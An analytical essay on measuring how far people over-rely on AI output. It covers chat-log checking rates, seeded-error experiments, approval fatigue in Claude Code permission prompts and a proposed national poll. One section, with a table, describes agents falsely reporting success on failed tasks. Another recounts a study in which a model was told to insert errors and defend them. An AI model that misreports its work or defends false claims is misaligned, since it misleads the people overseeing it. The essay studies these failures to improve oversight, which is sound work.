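*Signals, Evidence, and Context* is the largest study of checking in real conversations. It used a language model to label 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, taken from chats that people had published or agreed to share. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. Such replies were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five labelled replies, users questioned the chatbot in at least 71% of those replies. Such highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

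People did not necessarily over-rely in the other 71.3% of replies, because someone who looked a claim up in another window, found that it was right and carried on would count as accepting it. The study also leaves out answers that got no reply. It would therefore miss an analyst who copies a market figure and closes the chat, which may be the most important kind of case.

Chatbots also gave users little to check within the chat. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address in the saved records.

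A researcher with only the chat log would have missed most of the checking in Yazan and colleagues' experiment with a browser extension. Almost 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, but 72% opened at least one other source. Participants had less reason than usual to type anything, because the chatbot's answer was already on the screen.

Users who check an AI's work outside the conversation can look careless in the logs. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When the company's chatbot, Claude, produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation. Polished work may have made them less careful, but as Anthropic points out, they may have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague. Running code is usually a better check than asking the chatbot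 whether it works.

More detailed logs might reveal over-reliance directly. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They told the language model to include errors, such as false admission prices, and to defend them if challenged. They then counted the errors left in people's work or, for the ranking task, measured how much worse people did with the model than without it.

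In the trip-planning task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the other tasks, careful users read the instructions before using the model, while over-reliant users returned to it for each step.

In an employer's own logs, these patterns would indicate over-reliance only if the model's output was wrong. If the model's prices had all been correct, pasting whole paragraphs would have been an efficient way to plan the trip. Liu and colleagues could link copying to over-reliance because they had planted the errors themselves. Their participants were also mostly young, had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the model, so the patterns may not carry over to an office.

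### When fewer checks are warranted

People can sensibly check a tool's output less often when the tool improves. Suppose a check takes six minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, skipping the check wastes 12 minutes on average, so people should check. If a new version is wrong 5% of the time, skipping the check wastes only three minutes on average, so people should stop checking. A log would show that checking had collapsed, even though everyone had behaved sensibly.

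Something like this may have happened inside Anthropic. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, an AI coding agent that can edit files and run commands. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The two figures cover different sets of work, so they don't prove that the interventions people stopped making were unnecessary.

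Users can also change how they check an AI's work. Among customers, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A researcher could therefore conclude that people become more careless or more careful with experience, depending on whether they counted only approvals or only interruptions. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which fits both figures.

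*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a study of over 11,000 reviews of agents' code in which approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience, while reviewers' comments fell by 22%. It also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Neither figure shows that people had stopped paying attention. The agents' code may have improved, and if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects all the dangerous commands and no others will approve 99.9%.

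### Experiments on the decision to verify

An experimenter who knows which answers are wrong can see whether people check them. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none, so most people did not check answers selectively. More trusting people were much less likely to visit these websites.

A participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 70% better odds of giving the right answer when the chatbot was right, and about 30% worse odds when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out over all six questions.

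The benefit and harm of trust cancelled out partly because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If it had been right on 19 questions out of 20, the benefit would very probably have outweighed the harm. A researcher can therefore make trusting people look wise or foolish by choosing how many errors to include, so researchers who want to describe a country have to weight their results by how often real systems err.

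Counting how often people check AI answers isn't enough either, because checks can fail. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, but people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. This is weak evidence for checking AI with AI, since the researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree. The participants were also unusual, because most people who began the survey left after learning they had to install software to track their browsing.

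### Seeded errors

Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and record whether screeners notice them. This measures detection during ordinary work, where real weapons are too rare to provide enough data. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI drafts awaiting staff approval, then remove any that staff miss.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated safeguard, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of most manual approvals, blocked 89% of the same commands.

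This result is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because everyone should have refused. It probably still overstates the problem. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own code, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. We would also need to know what share of harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users did, they were still more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so they weren't approving entirely at random.

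Testers seem to have become less careful as they went on. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but 5% after more than 50 requests. Around 1950, Norman Mackworth found a similar decline, mostly within the first half hour, in people watching for rare signals. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so the drop to 5% could partly reflect which testers remained.

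Ordinary users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of single commands. The article concludes that people are good at judging plans, but they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another one. Anthropic could test their judgment by planting a serious flaw in some plans and seeing whether people reject those more often than the rest.

Seeding also works best with a comparison group that has no AI, because people might miss the same problems without it. The article recounts a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which people whose automated aid failed to flag a problem missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without an aid.

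Employers would have to tell staff that some errors are planted, which may make staff more careful than usual. The extra care is good for safety, but it would make the measured catch rate higher than the rate in a workplace without such a programme.

### Relying on an agent's report

A chatbot's user sees the whole answer, but someone who has an agent work for an hour may see only its summary. Suppose the analyst asks an agent for a market report with 40 figures, and it writes that it has compared each one with two sources. If she accepts this claim, she is relying on 40 figures and 80 comparisons without having seen any of the work.

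Whether reliance on an agent's report of success is warranted depends on how often such reports are correct, which can differ from how often the agent succeeds. For example, two agents might each attempt 100 tasks and never report a success as a failure.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 90 | 95 |
| Failures it admits | 9 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Reports of success | 91 | 99 |
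| False reports of success | 1 | 4 |

The newer agent does better work, but a user who accepts every report of success is misled four times as often. Real agents differ in this way, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did in OpenAI's coding tests.

Existing measures barely cover this kind of reliance. Verí looked for validated tests of whether individuals can supervise agents and found none that covered the full set of skills, which includes distinguishing an agent's claim to have finished from independent evidence that it has. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. A log of approvals records only a small part of this supervision.

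Users also rely on an agent to ask for help when it should. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Whether someone who never interrupts is supervising well may therefore depend on whether the agent stops at the right moments.

Researchers could seed errors here too. They might give people a report that all tests passed, attach a record showing that the agent never ran them, and see who opens the record.

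### A poll that could answer the question

An employer can plant errors in real work, but a government or a pollster can't do that to a whole country. They could instead add a paid task to an ordinary poll, along these lines:

1. Recruit 3,000 adults at random. Before anything else, ask them how often they can trust information generated by AI, in Quinnipiac's wording, and how many of 100 such answers they think are right.
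2. Take several hundred questions that people really ask, and collect answers from the most widely used current models, along with some agents' reports. Have specialists decide independently which are right, and discard those they disagree about.
3. Show each person 12 outputs, four of them wrong. For each one, the person chooses whether to use it, and can look up anything first. Show a random quarter of the sample outputs with the models' natural share of errors instead, to see whether the extra errors make people suspicious.
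4. Give everyone $10 to start with. Using a right output earns 50 cents. Using a wrong one costs 50 cents if the question has low stakes and $4.50 if it has high stakes. Not using an output changes nothing.
5. Have a separate random sample answer the same questions without AI, to show what people know or can find by themselves.
6. Repeat the poll every year with outputs from the models of the day, keeping about 50 old outputs each time.

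The payments make a low-stakes output worth using if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a high-stakes output worth using if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Checking takes time, as it does in real life. The pollsters should ask people what they checked rather than require them to install tracking software, which would drive many of them away.

New outputs are essential because old test questions become too easy for newer chatbots. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but newer ones could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write their own. If every output were new, however, nobody could tell whether people had improved or the errors had become easier to spot. The 50 old outputs would help to distinguish between these explanations. They should concern settled facts, since the right answer to one of the questions that Yazan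 and colleagues wrote changed shortly after the experiment.

If about a fifth of the sample said they trust AI most of the time, as in Quinnipiac's poll, the margin of error on how often this group uses wrong outputs would be roughly 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish results like these, which give the share of right outputs and the share of wrong outputs that each group uses.

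| People who trust AI | Everyone else | What it would mean for the trust question |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of right, 30% of wrong | 75% of right, 40% of wrong | It tracks warranted reliance |
| 90% of right, 60% of wrong | 70% of right, 30% of wrong | It tracks reliance, but not the ability to spot errors |
| 80% of right, 40% of wrong | 80% of right, 40% of wrong | It tracks neither |
| 80% of right, 60% of wrong | 80% of right, 30% of wrong | High trust is a warning sign |

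Only the first result would fully justify using the question to compare people. The second seems the most likely, given how trust worked in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Pollsters could then use the question to estimate how much people rely on AI, but they would need to know how often the models were right to say whether more reliance was good. If the models were right 95% of the time, the trusting group in the second row would earn more than everyone else at either level of stakes. If the models were right 70% of the time, that group would lose about $50 per 100 high-stakes outputs, and everyone else would lose about $16.

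Showing that the trust question measures trends in warranted reliance would take longer. Five yearly polls give only four changes, so pollsters should measure trust separately for subjects such as health, news and work to get more comparisons. The question would pass the test if trust rose in subjects where models had improved and fell where they had got worse, and if people's use of the outputs changed in the same direction. It would fail if trust dropped after an election while people went on using the same outputs, or if trust stayed level while people accepted more and more wrong outputs. If the general question failed but a question about a particular task passed, pollsters should use the task question instead.

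People may check AI output more when they take a poll at home with no deadline than they do at work, so the poll needs testing. Some employers who plant errors in AI output could have their staff take the poll. If those who do well in it catch no more planted errors at work than their colleagues, the poll would be no better a guide to reliance at work than the trust question.
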